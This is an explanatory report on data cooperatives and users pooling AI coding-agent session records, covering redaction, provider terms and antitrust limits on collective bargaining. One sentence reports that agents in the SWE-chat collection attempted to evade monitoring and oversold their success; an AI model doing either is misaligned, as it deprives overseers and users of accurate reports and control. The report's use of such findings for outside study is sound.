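The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would make registration voluntary for data intermediaries. It would also let them keep the service functionally separate from their other business instead of requiring a separate legal entity. These changes would lower costs for a small cooperative with no lawyer on staff. They would also let less careful intermediaries operate without registering, and members would have to judge for themselves which ones are careful.

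### Which obstacles matter most

The table ranks the obstacles from most to least serious and gives an example of how someone got round each one. The ranking is partly a matter of judgement because there are so few cases.

| Obstacle | Evidence | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Little money per member | One farm's records are useless to a developer, so JoinData charges for transport | MIDATA never promised payment |
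| Cost of recruiting | GiSC's 10,000 conversations produced at most 1,300 members | JoinData started with its founders' customers |
| Dependence on the company that holds the data | Lely had to adapt its software before farmers could share | Driver's Seat recorded trips with its own app |
| Few buyers | Driver's Seat relied on local and state governments | JoinData serves feed firms and accountants who need the data anyway |
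| Effort of governance | JoinData's farmers have no direct vote, and The Drivers Cooperative split | Catalyst Farming has only four partners |
| Reliance on grants and sponsors | JoinData's founders paid to start it, and AHDB is seeking funds | Farmers Business Network sells other products |

Low income ranks first among these problems because it makes the others harder to solve. A cooperative that earns €1 per member can't pay recruiters, engineers to maintain connections or staff to organise a meaningful vote. Low income is also why cooperatives rely on grants and sponsors. Recruiting ranks second because a cooperative needs members before it has anything to sell, and GiSC could not recruit cheaply even among farmers who liked the idea. Cotton Grower's *MoneyBoll* reports that it was hard to persuade growers to share data at all, and that Deere had found the same.

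Dependence on the data holder is arguably the most serious problem for data cooperatives, but it does not alone determine whether they survive. Driver's Seat got around it and still ran short of money, while JoinData has kept going despite gaps in the data that machine makers supply. Catalyst Farming, a partnership of four large English farms covering 7,500 hectares, has no recruiting problem and hardly any need for formal votes. *The first job AI found on farm?* (Morrison, 2026) reports that it still has to deal with systems that don't connect to each other.

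The services that have lasted have similar origins, backing and business models. JoinData and DjustConnect, a similar platform in Flanders, both began in dairy farming, where feed suppliers, milk processors and accountants were already exchanging records. Both are backed by an established institution, which for DjustConnect is ILVO, the Flemish agricultural research institute. Both sell companies a convenient way to get data they need for routine business, instead of selling the data to whoever wants to learn from it. DjustConnect won a European award in February 2026, in a category for user engagement and financial sustainability (ILVO, 2026). It's hard to know how it would fare without ILVO, and neither platform has much experience of refusing a company's terms on farmers' behalf.

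Early data cooperatives had to work without access rights, as their supporters can fairly point out. GiSC and JoinData both started years before the EU's Data Act, and Driver's Seat had no comparable law. In 2021 Siddarth listed portability and interoperability rules among the things that cooperatives would need. Since September 2025, Dutch farmers have been able to demand the data from a milking robot even if its maker does not want to cooperate. Machine makers seem to be connecting to data-sharing platforms. In March 2026 the Belgian manufacturer AVR linked its potato machinery to DjustConnect so that farmers could retrieve yield data automatically, according to MyEasyFarm (2026), the software company involved. The companies might have done this without any new law.

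The reply is strongest on the supply of data and weak elsewhere, because a right of access doesn't bring in members or buyers. Even on supply, GiSC spent three years working on maps that farmers were entitled to request, which suggests that turning a right into a working connection is slow. The Flemish farmers' union Boerenbond likewise says that the current rules give farmers clear rights but leave many bottlenecks in practice. A cooperative that starts now, under the Data Act, would be a much fairer test.

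### What a cooperative for agent users would need

People who use AI agents would start with a large advantage over farmers because Claude Code already saves its session records on the user's own machine. A cooperative could collect those records without asking Anthropic to build a connection. For agents that run in the cloud, the cooperative would depend on the provider's export tools or on members' portability rights under the GDPR.

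To recruit, the cooperative would need a service that is useful to its first hundred members. It could remove passwords and client names from session records, keep a searchable archive, or show members which agent does best on their kind of work, much as Farmers Business Network compares seeds. The cooperative would also do better to approach professional associations and freelancers' groups than to advertise to the public, because specialists, whose sessions are worth the most, would be easier to find there.

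A copy of the records is not enough to bargain with if the provider has the originals. Members would also have to switch off training on their data in their accounts, even if that means giving up the agent. Freelancers often work on code owned by a client, and employees on code owned by their employer, so the cooperative would have to check that members are entitled to share what they contribute. That requirement could easily exclude the most valuable sessions.

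JoinData holds three assemblies a year. That would be too few for a cooperative of agent users to approve each use of its data, because users' reactions to an agent quickly go out of date. Members could instead vote once a year on standing rules, such as allowing training on corrections but never on file contents, and let staff apply them. In the EU, each member would still have to consent to the use of their personal data.

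Finding buyers may be a cooperative's hardest task. The large providers already have plenty of ordinary sessions, so the likelier customers are smaller model developers, companies that build tests for agents, and firms that want a model for one specialised kind of work. But the large providers' terms commonly forbid customers from using an agent's output to develop competing models. A session record consists mostly of that output, so a buyer would want legal assurance before training on it. The members' own prompts and corrections carry less legal risk, but they are much less useful alone.

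Distributing the surplus per session would encourage members to have agents generate thousands of sessions. An equal dividend would avoid this but give specialists little reason to stay. The cooperative could instead pay a fixed price for specific kinds of work that a buyer has requested, after checking that a person did the work, and spend the rest of the surplus on services for all members.

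## Users who pool their own agent session records

A cooperative of agent users would need members, staff and buyers before it could sell anything. In 2026 some developers published their own sessions for anyone to use without forming one. They didn't need the provider's help, because Codex and Pi, a smaller coding agent, keep their session files on the user's disk, as Claude Code does.

People who use agents that run remotely, such as GitHub's cloud agent and Google's Gemini Spark, are in much the same position as farmers, because they get only what the provider displays or lets them export.

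### From a private folder to a public dataset

Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, began to support agent session files in April 2026. According to its *Agent Traces on the Hub* (2026), users can upload sessions from Claude Code, Codex and Pi without converting them, and the site shows each one in a viewer. In *Agent Traces*, its guide to the feature, Hugging Face advises anyone unsure what their files contain to keep the dataset private.

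A program called DataClaw had already turned the idea into a protest. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. They had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DataClaw's developer objected that Anthropic had built its own models on information the world shared freely, and was now stopping others from doing the same. He calls the program "a performance art project", but it works:

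1. The user chooses which agents' sessions to include, looks through a list of every project folder and excludes any that should stay private.
2. The program writes the remaining sessions to a local file. It shortens file paths, replaces user names with codes, and removes email addresses and anything that looks like a password or access key.
3. The user searches the file for their own full name, confirms that they have looked for client names and private links, and reads a sample. The instructions suggest 20 sessions.
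4. If the user approves, the program uploads the file to their own Hugging Face account, with a tag that lets other people find all such datasets and combine them.

The early version exported prompts, replies, tool calls and the model's reasoning, but not the tools' results. A reader could see that an agent had run the tests but not what the tests printed.

Trace Commons, a non-profit project that began in June 2026, gathers donated agent session records into one shared dataset. A developer adds a command to their agent and runs it after a session. The command checks that the developer's project is public, strips paths, user names and secrets on the developer's own machine, and lists what it removed. It sends nothing until the developer confirms. A maintainer then reviews the donation before it goes public, and the donor can remain anonymous. Trace Commons accepts only work on public, openly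 licensed code. According to the Hacker News post *Donate your Claude Code traces to an open CC-BY-4.0 dataset* by _josh_meyer_, the dataset's licence is CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse the data, even commercially, if they credit the source.

Other tools now offer something similar. opentraces asks people who use agents for open-source work to review and share their sessions. On 1 December, Stephan Janssen announced in *DevoxxGenie 1.20.0* (2026) that his coding assistant could record its runs, redact them and upload them to Hugging Face.

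### How much users have pooled

The two donation drives started small. Around its launch, Trace Commons listed two sessions on Hugging Face, one of which, judging by its title, was about polishing the Trace Commons website. The collection may have grown a good deal since. By the end of June, *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had found 32 DataClaw datasets with 2,228 sessions. More than 2,000 people have starred DataClaw on GitHub, which is a way to bookmark or applaud a project. Even if that count of datasets missed some, far more people liked the idea than donated sessions, as the Texas farmers' cooperative had also found with its own project.

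Researchers have found many more sessions by searching for records that developers had already published for their own reasons. *SWE-chat*, the Stanford collection, is the largest of the pools compared here. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an early version of SWE-chat with sessions from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories alongside the code. Developers had left thousands of these histories in public projects.

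| Pool | How the sessions became public | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Commons | Developers donate them one at a time | 2 sessions | June 2026 |
| DataClaw | Developers publish their history in bulk | 2,228 sessions in 32 datasets | June 2026 |
| Pi users' datasets | Developers publish them with Pi's sharing tools | 2,397 sessions in 29 datasets | June 2026 |
| SpecStory histories | Developers save them in public projects | 14,789 sessions from 1,441 projects | April 2026 |
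| SWE-chat | Developers switch on public logging | About 17,800 sessions from 707 projects | September 2026 |

SpecStory and the logging tool behind SWE-chat give developers a searchable history of their own work, while DataClaw and Trace Commons mostly ask developers to share their sessions out of generosity. The first two have produced larger collections, which suggests that a useful tool attracts more contributors than an appeal does, though the appeals are also newer. *AgentLogs* is far larger still, with 635,886 sessions. They could be collected without asking developers to do anything, because GitHub displays its cloud agent's logs.

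Session counts are a poor guide to a dataset's size in tokens. The University of Washington's *TraceLab* (2026), a dataset for studying the load that coding agents put on servers, has about 4,300 sessions but 55 billion tokens, or nearly 13 million per session. The total probably includes the same text again each time the model rereads the conversation. If SWE-chat's sessions averaged as many tokens, they would total about 230 billion.

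Jackson and colleagues say Cursor collects "billions of tokens" of data for one five-hour training cycle. If that means 5 billion, which is a guess, SWE-chat contains enough for about 45 cycles, or nine to ten days of training. Developers on a few hundred projects took several months to produce that much data. If Cursor counts tokens differently, the estimate could be many times too high or too low.

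This comparison covers only volume, not quality. About 69% of SWE-chat's sessions come from Claude Code. Those sessions record reactions to a competitor's agent, often to versions no longer in use, so they would do little for Cursor's loop. They would be more useful to a company that trains a new model by example.

### What SWE-chat showed

The transcripts in SWE-chat come from a logging tool made by the software company Entire. The tool saves the full transcript of each session in a separate branch of the project, a parallel version of its files, so transcripts from public projects are also public. Baumann and colleagues search GitHub for these branches, download the transcripts and keep those from projects whose licences allow redistribution. They then remove names, email addresses, phone numbers and access keys.

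The collection gives users much information that previously only providers had. In 41.1% of sessions the agent wrote at least 99% of the code that the developer saved, a practice known as *vibe coding*. On Baumann and colleagues' project site, the share of such sessions over a rolling two weeks rises from 18.3% in February to 52.6% in early September. The most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. Agents stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns.

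The median vibe coding session cost $2.71 in computing per 100 lines saved, compared with $0.92 when the developer and the agent both wrote code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in vibe coding sessions and 0.12 in sessions where the human wrote everything. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of projects, so the method may not fully explain these differences.

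Outsiders have also used the sessions to check agents' conduct. Baumann and colleagues report that Transluce, a research organisation, found severe attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and agents overselling their success in 1.8%. A provider could run the same check on its own logs, but its customers would have to trust the result.

### Turning shared sessions into a test

Wu and colleagues at Meta set out to use records that other people gave away to build tasks that any agent could attempt, in which the user reveals requirements gradually, as real users do. They started with 11,260 sessions from DataClaw, Pi users, SWE-chat and developers of Hyperswitch, a payments system.

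Simple rules first removed sessions that lacked repeated user messages, code changes or an identifiable public project. A language model then rejected work that depended on something outside the project, such as a live service or a private password. For each remaining session, an agent restored the code to its original state, created tests and wrote instructions for a simulated user. Just under 1% of sessions, 109 in all, became tasks. The yield was 1.3% for DataClaw and 0.8% for SWE-chat, so donated sessions were at least as usable as the others.

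The simulated user has information about what the original developer wanted and roughly when they intervened. After each turn, it either sends a message or sends nothing, depending on what the new agent has done. When four people compared pairs of conversations and tried to identify the real user, they picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Seven models attempted every task twice. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, succeeding in 63% of attempts, and MiniMax-2.7 did worst, with 40%. The better models also needed fewer corrections, 1.38 per task for the best against 2.17 for the worst. The scores slightly understate performance, because some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, can't show up in the finished code. Even the original solutions met the standard only 78% of the time.

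A test like this helps users as well as Meta. Someone deciding whether to leave a provider can see how its agent compares on real developers' tasks, not only on puzzles the provider selected.

### Secrets, employers and terms of service

A session record is hard to clean because private information can appear anywhere in it. DataClaw's developer warns that its redaction is "NOT foolproof" and is especially likely to miss unusual secrets and other people's details. In the login example, the program would probably remove a customer's email address from a test file but might leave the customer's name in the comment beside it. Pi's sharing tool also has a language model review each session, and uploads only those that pass.

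TraceLab took the safest approach and removed all tool inputs and outputs. The remaining data is fine for studying server load, but it leaves little for a coding model to learn from. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because a donor who deletes a dataset can't delete the copies that others have downloaded.

Many people can't legally share their best sessions. In the United States, employers normally own the copyright in code that employees write for their jobs, and contracts often give clients the same right over a freelancer's work. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also allow an organisation to take control of an account that someone opened with an email address it provided, and to see what is in the account.

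Trace Commons avoids these disputes by refusing private, proprietary and client code. But that excludes most of the specialised commercial work that would give a group bargaining power.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both assign the output, which is the agent's half of the record, to the user. However, OpenAI forbids using it to develop competing models, and its *Business Terms* include a similar ban for companies, with exceptions. Anthropic forbids using its services to develop competing products or train AI models, or helping another person to do so.

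None of these clauses mentions publishing a session. A donor who posts a session hasn't trained anything, and a stranger who downloads it may have no contract with the provider that covers its use. But Anthropic could argue that a donor who publishes sessions so that others can train on them is helping them compete. An open licence doesn't settle this, because donors can license only their own rights and can't release themselves from a contract.

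Anthropic complained in February about 16 million exchanges, roughly 70 times the number of user prompts in SWE-chat. A company willing to break the rules can produce Claude's answers in bulk without donors, but it can't so easily produce real users' corrections.

### Who donates and who can download

The volunteers in SWE-chat are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own project, where the company's developers build the logging tool. The collection also leaves out many failures, because the tool doesn't publish a session if the developer gives up and saves nothing.

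Baumann and colleagues estimate how much the absence of abandoned sessions could inflate the collection's average success score, which is 73.2 out of 100. If the missing sessions made up 30% of all sessions and each scored zero, the true average would be 51.2. A model trained on the pool would get too few examples of hopeless sessions, which are among the most useful for teaching it when to stop and ask.

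Large AI companies can also use the pools, although they need them least. SWE-chat's licence requires only attribution, according to *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which uses SWE-chat to build another test. Anthropic's researchers have used it to study developers' expertise, and Meta's researchers have used it to build simulated developers. A large provider can add the public sessions to its own private ones, which a small competitor doesn't have.

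### Whether pooling creates leverage

The case for open pools starts with users' ability to take their data elsewhere. Giving data to a rival was the stronger threat in Vincent and Hecht's simulations, but a rival also needs a strong base model to compete with the leading coding agents. Anyone can now download one. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released for others to use. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 rivalled Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a fraction of the price. With enough public sessions, other companies could try the same without first attracting Cursor's users.

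Open pools could also help a group estimate what its data is worth, which only the provider can measure at present. Researchers with a large public pool could train a small model with and without the sessions of database specialists, for example, and publish the difference in performance. The specialists would then know roughly what to ask for.

The argument against publishing pooled sessions is that members can no longer withhold them. The specialists in the worked example had bargaining power because the provider couldn't easily get such sessions elsewhere. If they published their sessions under an open licence, the provider could download them. It would lose only the time spent waiting for the files and the effort of cleaning them, and the members would have almost nothing to bargain over. Publishing also weakens the bargaining position of people who never donated, because the published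 sessions can replace some of those they are withholding.

Trace Commons urges developers to donate their sessions "instead" of letting them go to a few companies, but donors who leave their provider's training setting on still let the provider train on those sessions. Their donations may help the provider's competitors all the same.

The second case is stronger for now. The pools are too small to improve a rival much, and they also help the largest providers, though less. Rivals with more data would still need computing power. After Composer 2.5, Cursor joined SpaceXAI to train a much larger model with ten times the computing power, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*. Open pools are more valuable as a public good that lets outsiders study agents and compare them fairly than as a source of bargaining power.

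A group that wants leverage could collect the same files and restrict who gets them. Members would opt out of training in their accounts, as in a cooperative, and license the pool only to smaller developers that agreed not to pass it on. They could also delay publishing sessions by, say, six months, so that researchers would eventually get the data while the group kept control of the recent reactions that matter most for training on live use. They would again need an organisation to manage access and enforce the licence, which is what makes data cooperatives expensive.

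Individual users can benefit from their session records without publishing them. *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own* (Corvoysier, 2026) describes funes, a Hugging Face tool that turns the session files on a user's machine into a searchable memory for several agents, including Claude Code and Codex. A new agent can then look up why the developer abandoned an approach months earlier while using a different agent. This makes it easier to change providers, because users keep the history of their work.

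## Negotiating through a representative, and the limits set by competition law

A group that licenses its session records only to small developers needs someone to write the licence, answer buyers and turn large ones away. In a cooperative, the same people usually also have to store the data and find customers. A group can instead appoint a body whose main task is to negotiate with AI companies for the people whose data those companies use, much as a union negotiates with employers. Screenwriters and actors have obtained some terms on AI training through their unions. Competition law is an obstacle for self-employed people, though mostly not for union members, because it treats many agreements among separate sellers as cartels.

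### The proposal for collective bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) gives the fullest version of the idea. It argues that competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit, which for information is almost nothing. People who produce information can therefore earn a return only if something limits its spread or use, such as copyright, secrecy or the effort of extracting anything useful from it. AI greatly reduces that effort. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect the gains to go to the companies with the most capital, while journalists, researchers and artists have less and less reason to produce anything new.

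Information now tends to end up either under one company's control or in public, where the best-funded companies can do the most with it. Vincent and colleagues instead want a trusted intermediary to hold many producers' information and release it on negotiated terms. The terms would cover what a company may use the data for, what it must report back and how it will pay contributors later.

An intermediary needs several tools to do this:

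- *Escrow and inspection.* A buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and once they have seen it they have less reason to pay. Software that lets a company test a dataset without keeping a copy would ease this problem.
- *Provenance tracking.* The intermediary has to know where each record came from and where it went.
- *Estimates of value.* Both sides need some idea of how much a dataset improves a model, or they can't tell a good offer from a bad one.
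- *Control over other routes.* If a company can scrape the same material from the web, it has no reason to negotiate.

The main cases are journalists, researchers and creative workers, whose unions and professional bodies could negotiate for them. But Vincent and colleagues also want consumers and communities to appoint representatives, and they include "user records from LLM products" (large language model products) in the information to bargain over.

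### What changes for people who use agents

The economic argument is much weaker for session records than for journalism. A newspaper may give up investigations that nobody pays for, but a developer will repair a login page even if nobody pays for the record, because they need the page to work. The record is a by-product, so people are unlikely to stop producing it. The other concern, that a few companies gain power from everyone's work while the people who supplied it have no say, does apply to agent users.

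A newspaper can also keep its archive behind a paywall until it reaches a deal, but agent users can't withhold their data this way because the provider receives most of a session while the agent is working. Escrow doesn't help against a company that already has the records, though it could help a group that wanted to offer them to a competitor. In talks with the provider, a representative's only leverage would be its members' permission to train on their data and their continued business.

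That permission has one advantage over a newspaper's copyright. American courts are still deciding whether AI companies need a copyright owner's consent to train on published work, but the large providers have already promised not to train on the ordinary sessions of users who opt out. An agent user's refusal is therefore effective however the copyright cases end, as long as the provider keeps its promise. The promise is part of the provider's terms, which the provider can rewrite.

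A representative of agent users would have to tell members that a thumbs-up can release a whole conversation, rather than block web scrapers. It would have to accept that the provider can also get data from staff sessions, public collections and simulated users. It would also have to find its members, because an accountant and a game developer who use the same agent usually have nothing else in common.

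### A choir dataset and a pilot for newsrooms

RadicalxChange, the foundation where Prewitt works, has tried to put the idea into practice in two projects described in its paper *Sectoral Data Bargaining*. In the first, it worked with the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, the Serpentine gallery's technology programme, King's College London and two legal firms on rules for governing a dataset of British choir recordings. In the second, it and the OpenMined Foundation are building a tool that would let news organisations, or a body representing the whole sector, control which AI companies may train on their unpublished or paywalled data.

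The news tool is still in development, and RadicalxChange reports no licence negotiated through it, so nobody can yet say whether it improves the terms. The choir project has a better starting position than agent users would, because a representative who is involved when a dataset is created can set terms before any company has a copy.

RadicalxChange's principles also give every individual the right to opt out of the intermediary. This protects people who disagree with the intermediary, but it lets companies approach them separately. The principles allow an intermediary to develop its own models from members' data as well as negotiate, so it would have an alternative if talks failed.

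### Consent by a randomly chosen assembly

Most representatives are volunteers or win elections in which few people vote. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose choosing them by lottery instead. Their *consent assembly* adapts the citizens' assemblies that governments in Ireland, France and elsewhere have used for questions such as abortion and climate policy. It would work roughly as follows:

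1. A regulator or a company submits a written request that describes a proposed use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects.
2. The organisers invite a random sample of people. Citizens' assemblies typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations, then draw between 30 and 200 members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, income and so on. A consent assembly might also balance people who care a lot about privacy with people who don't.
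3. Members spend a day or more learning about the subject from companies, regulators, lawyers and campaigners.
4. They discuss the request in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator. Ideally they can negotiate conditions with the organisations that want the data, and they can refuse.

An assembly would decide for each purpose, such as advertising, and could then vary its decision by type of company. For agents, one assembly might set the terms on which every provider could train coding models on session records, so that no provider would be at a disadvantage for accepting stricter terms than its competitors. Kyi and colleagues also suggest that some groups may need to decide separately, which would suit specialists whose sessions are unusually valuable or sensitive.

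The evidence comes from citizens' assemblies in politics. In one analysis the paper cites, three quarters of the policies proposed by such assemblies had the support of over 90% of members. That is encouraging, although an assembly may put forward only proposals its members already agree on. Nobody has yet run a consent assembly, which the paper presents as a speculative design.

The bigger difficulty is that a citizens' assembly lacks authority. Governments often aren't bound by its recommendations, and a provider would have even less reason to follow them unless a law required it. An assembly also can't consent for an individual under the GDPR. Its most realistic use is probably to decide what a representative should ask for. A hundred randomly chosen Copilot subscribers who had spent a weekend on the subject could give a better account of what subscribers want than the few who answer a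 survey.

### Why separate sellers can't simply agree

American competition law, usually called antitrust law, rests on the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. According to Sagers's *Antitrust and Organized Labor*, this covers almost any agreement among competitors that unreasonably reduces competition between them. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements on price and many joint refusals to deal. A group can't defend a fixed price by showing that it was fair or that the buyer was more powerful.

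In 1983, about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended people too poor to pay agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, although each was a small operator facing one large buyer. If the 8,000 database specialists in the earlier example were freelancers and refused to license their sessions until the provider paid them $93 each, they would be in much the same legal position.

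Vincent and colleagues think that competition law may be the most basic obstacle to their plan, since producers who fear a lawsuit won't organise. They ask the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice to publish a *safe harbour*, a statement of which joint ventures are lawful. They also acknowledge the reason for the law, which is that collective action by labour can create a cartel that is itself bad for markets.

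Songwriters sell together through music-licensing societies, which offer broadcasters a single licence for millions of songs. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat this as automatically illegal. The licence was in effect a new product that no composer could supply alone, and composers remained free to license their own songs directly. A pool of session records could follow the same model, because a buyer wants thousands of consistent records and would struggle to contract with every developer.

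The music licence is lawful partly because every member may also deal separately, but that freedom would weaken a group of agent users. A provider could reject the group's price and win members over one at a time, with the small discounts that Bergemann and colleagues' model suggests.

### Whether the exemptions for workers and farmers cover data

Unions would break the same rules if Congress hadn't exempted them. Hafiz (2025) describes how Congress used antitrust law to adopt a new federal labour policy in 1914. Section 6 of that year's Clayton Act declares that "the labor of a human being is not a commodity or article of commerce" and allows labour and agricultural organisations to exist and pursue their lawful aims. The Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 stopped courts from blocking most strikes and boycotts. These laws protect what workers do together, and judges have also created an exemption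 that protects many of the contracts unions sign with employers.

Even a union isn't fully exempt from antitrust law. The Federalist Society's *Union Monopolies and Section 2 of the Sherman Antitrust Act* argues that the exemption covers strikes and boycotts but may not cover the separate offence of monopolising a market. Truth on the Market's *Antitrust Applies to Unions as Well as to Employers* (2025) takes the same view. This could matter to a body that represented most users of coding agents.

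Supporters of data bargaining often describe producing data as a form of labour, and a developer who corrects an agent's mistake is certainly doing work. But courts distinguish people who sell their labour from people who sell what their labour produces. In 1942 the Supreme Court refused to give an antitrust exemption to a union of independent fishermen who bargained with canneries over the sale of their fish. In 2022 a federal appeals court did exempt jockeys in Puerto Rico who refused to race, whether or not they were employees, because the dispute was over pay for their labour.

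The labor exemption in US antitrust law protects workers who bargain together over pay for their labor. In *Confederación Hípica de Puerto Rico v. Confederación de Jinetes Puertorriqueños* (2022), the First Circuit applied it to jockeys, whether or not they were employees. The exemption does not cover disputes over the sale of goods, such as the fish in *Columbia River Packers Association v. Hinton* (1942). A person whom an AI company pays to correct its agent is like the jockeys. A subscriber who corrects the agent while repairing a client's login page works for the client and pays the AI company, and only the record of the work goes to the company. A court would probably treat that record like the fish, so the exemption would not protect subscribers who bargained together over it.

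The labour exemption is more useful to employees who bargain with their own employer. A union at a software company could ask the employer to keep staff sessions out of any programme that lets a provider train on them, or to tell the union before joining one. The employer signs the provider's contract, so it can grant either request.

The Capper–Volstead Act of 1922 gives farmers their own exemption, which lets them process and market their products together and agree on a price. The association must work for its members' mutual benefit, do at least half of its business by value with members, and either give each member one vote or cap its dividends at 8% a year. Every member must also be a farmer, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1978 when it ruled that a marketing association for chicken producers was not protected. JoinData would not qualify because its members include a bank.

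Congress wrote the act for products like grain and milk, and a judge would have to read it broadly to count a yield file as an agricultural product. The lesser-known Cooperative Marketing Act of 1926 is more relevant because it allows farmers to exchange crop, market and statistical information with one another, directly or through an agent they choose. That supports pooling yield data to compare seeds, but the text doesn't mention selling the pooled data to a manufacturer at an agreed price. Neither law covers developers, accountants or anyone else who uses an AI agent outside farming.

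### Proposals for new exemptions

In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* recommended that Congress consider letting "rights holders" negotiate payment from AI companies collectively without antitrust liability. A commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that joint negotiation could raise antitrust concerns without such legislation.

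The proposal would help agent users only slightly. "Rights holders" suggests people with copyrights. That may include a developer who owns the code in a session, but is unlikely to include someone whose contribution is a rejected edit. The recommendation also covers only compensation, and the White House says that the law shouldn't settle when AI companies need a licence. A group could therefore negotiate legally, but the company would be free to ignore it.

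A state can also protect private bargaining from antitrust law if it sets out the policy clearly and supervises the results. This protection builds on a 1943 Supreme Court ruling that antitrust law didn't apply to a California programme restricting raisin sales to support their price, because the state itself ran it. Massachusetts voters approved state-supervised bargaining for ride-hailing drivers in 2024, and Vincent and colleagues mention the doctrine as a possible route for data. But the White House also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and a provider would surely argue that a state law on bargaining over training data regulates AI development.

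The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they shared information about cyber threats. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites this precedent and describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would similarly exempt AI companies that share information about risks from their models, while letting the government ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. An exemption designed the same way could protect a registered body that negotiates data terms for users, but the current proposal would only make it easier for the providers to cooperate.

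### The position in the European Union

EU competition law bans restrictive agreements between *undertakings*, a term for anyone engaged in economic activity. Employees aren't undertakings, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 1999 that collective agreements between unions and employers on working conditions fall outside the ban. Freelancers are normally undertakings, but in 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that let many self-employed people without staff bargain collectively over working conditions. It promised not to act against those who negotiate with a company that has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover.

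The guidelines would protect freelance translators who together asked an agency not to train a model on their translations, since the agency buys their work. They don't fit the translators' dealings with the provider of their AI agent, because there the translators are the customers. EU farm law doesn't fit either, since it allows recognised producer organisations to jointly negotiate sales of agricultural products.

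The Data Governance Act comes closest to providing a legal basis for collective negotiation, because its definition of a data cooperative includes negotiating terms for members. But the act leaves competition law fully in force. A cooperative of hobbyists could negotiate with little risk of breaching it, while a cooperative of small businesses would have to check that it wasn't fixing the price of their data.

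Australia has a more direct model. Since 2021, businesses with an annual turnover below A$10 million have been able to bargain collectively with a customer or supplier after filing a short notice with the competition regulator. Freelance developers could use this exemption to ask an AI provider for better terms together, but it wouldn't cover a data strike because it doesn't allow collective boycotts.

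### Turning off a setting together

A data strike by ordinary users is legally much safer than the lawyers' boycott. Each user relies on a setting the provider offers, and the users aren't selling anything to the provider or competing with one another to supply it. In Europe, people acting as private consumers aren't undertakings. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the constitutional right to free speech protects a consumer boycott with political aims, but it later refused to apply that protection to the Washington lawyers, who wanted higher pay for themselves.

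There seems to be no court ruling on a data strike, so the risk has to be judged from these general principles:

- If a privacy group publishes instructions for turning off training and leaves the decision to its readers, there is hardly any risk.
- If private users promise one another to keep training off until the provider shortens its retention period, the risk is small. They are asking for a change in a product they buy.
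- If freelance developers make the same promise, they should take legal advice. They run businesses and compete for clients, although they don't compete by selling session records.
- If those freelancers refuse to share their sessions until the provider pays each of them an agreed sum, they come close to what the lawyers did.

Competition law therefore restricts demands for a fixed payment the most, and private users' demands for privacy or notice the least. A representative who wanted to avoid a lawsuit would have good reason to begin with privacy or notice.

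### Business customers, screenwriters and actors

Some groups already have better terms than individual users, and their positions show what a representative would need.

| Group | Who negotiates | What the other side loses if talks fail | Terms on AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Each company's own buyers and lawyers | The whole contract | No training by default |
| Screenwriters | Their union, the Writers Guild of America | New scripts, as in the 2023 strike | Written notice and a meeting when a studio licenses scripts |
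| Actors | Their union, SAG-AFTRA | Filming | The same, plus consent and payment rules for digital replicas |
| Individual agent users | Nobody | One subscription, or one person's data | Usually a setting |

*Business customers* didn't need to act together. A company that buys 5,000 subscriptions at $20 a month pays the provider $1.2 million a year. On the invented figures used earlier, losing the employees' data would cost the provider about $5,000, so it would be foolish to risk the contract for the data.

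The ratio is the same for a single subscriber, but a company's lawyers can refuse to sign unless the data terms are acceptable, and the provider loses 5,000 subscriptions if they do. Individuals rarely choose an agent for its data terms. If they did so in large numbers, providers would have the same reason to exclude their data from training.

Small firms also benefit, since a team of ten on a standard business plan gets the same exclusion as a bank without negotiating. Where the provider's terms allow it, a professional association might therefore do better to buy a business plan for its members than to bargain over consumer terms. Small buyers often purchase jointly, which is usually lawful when their combined share of the market is modest. However, the association would control the accounts, so members would have to trust it with their work.

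A months-long screenwriters' strike and a summer actors' strike brought much of Hollywood to a halt in 2023. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99% of voting members approved the screenwriters' resulting contract, which set rules for the use of AI. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026), under these rules a studio can't use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and can't require a writer to use AI.

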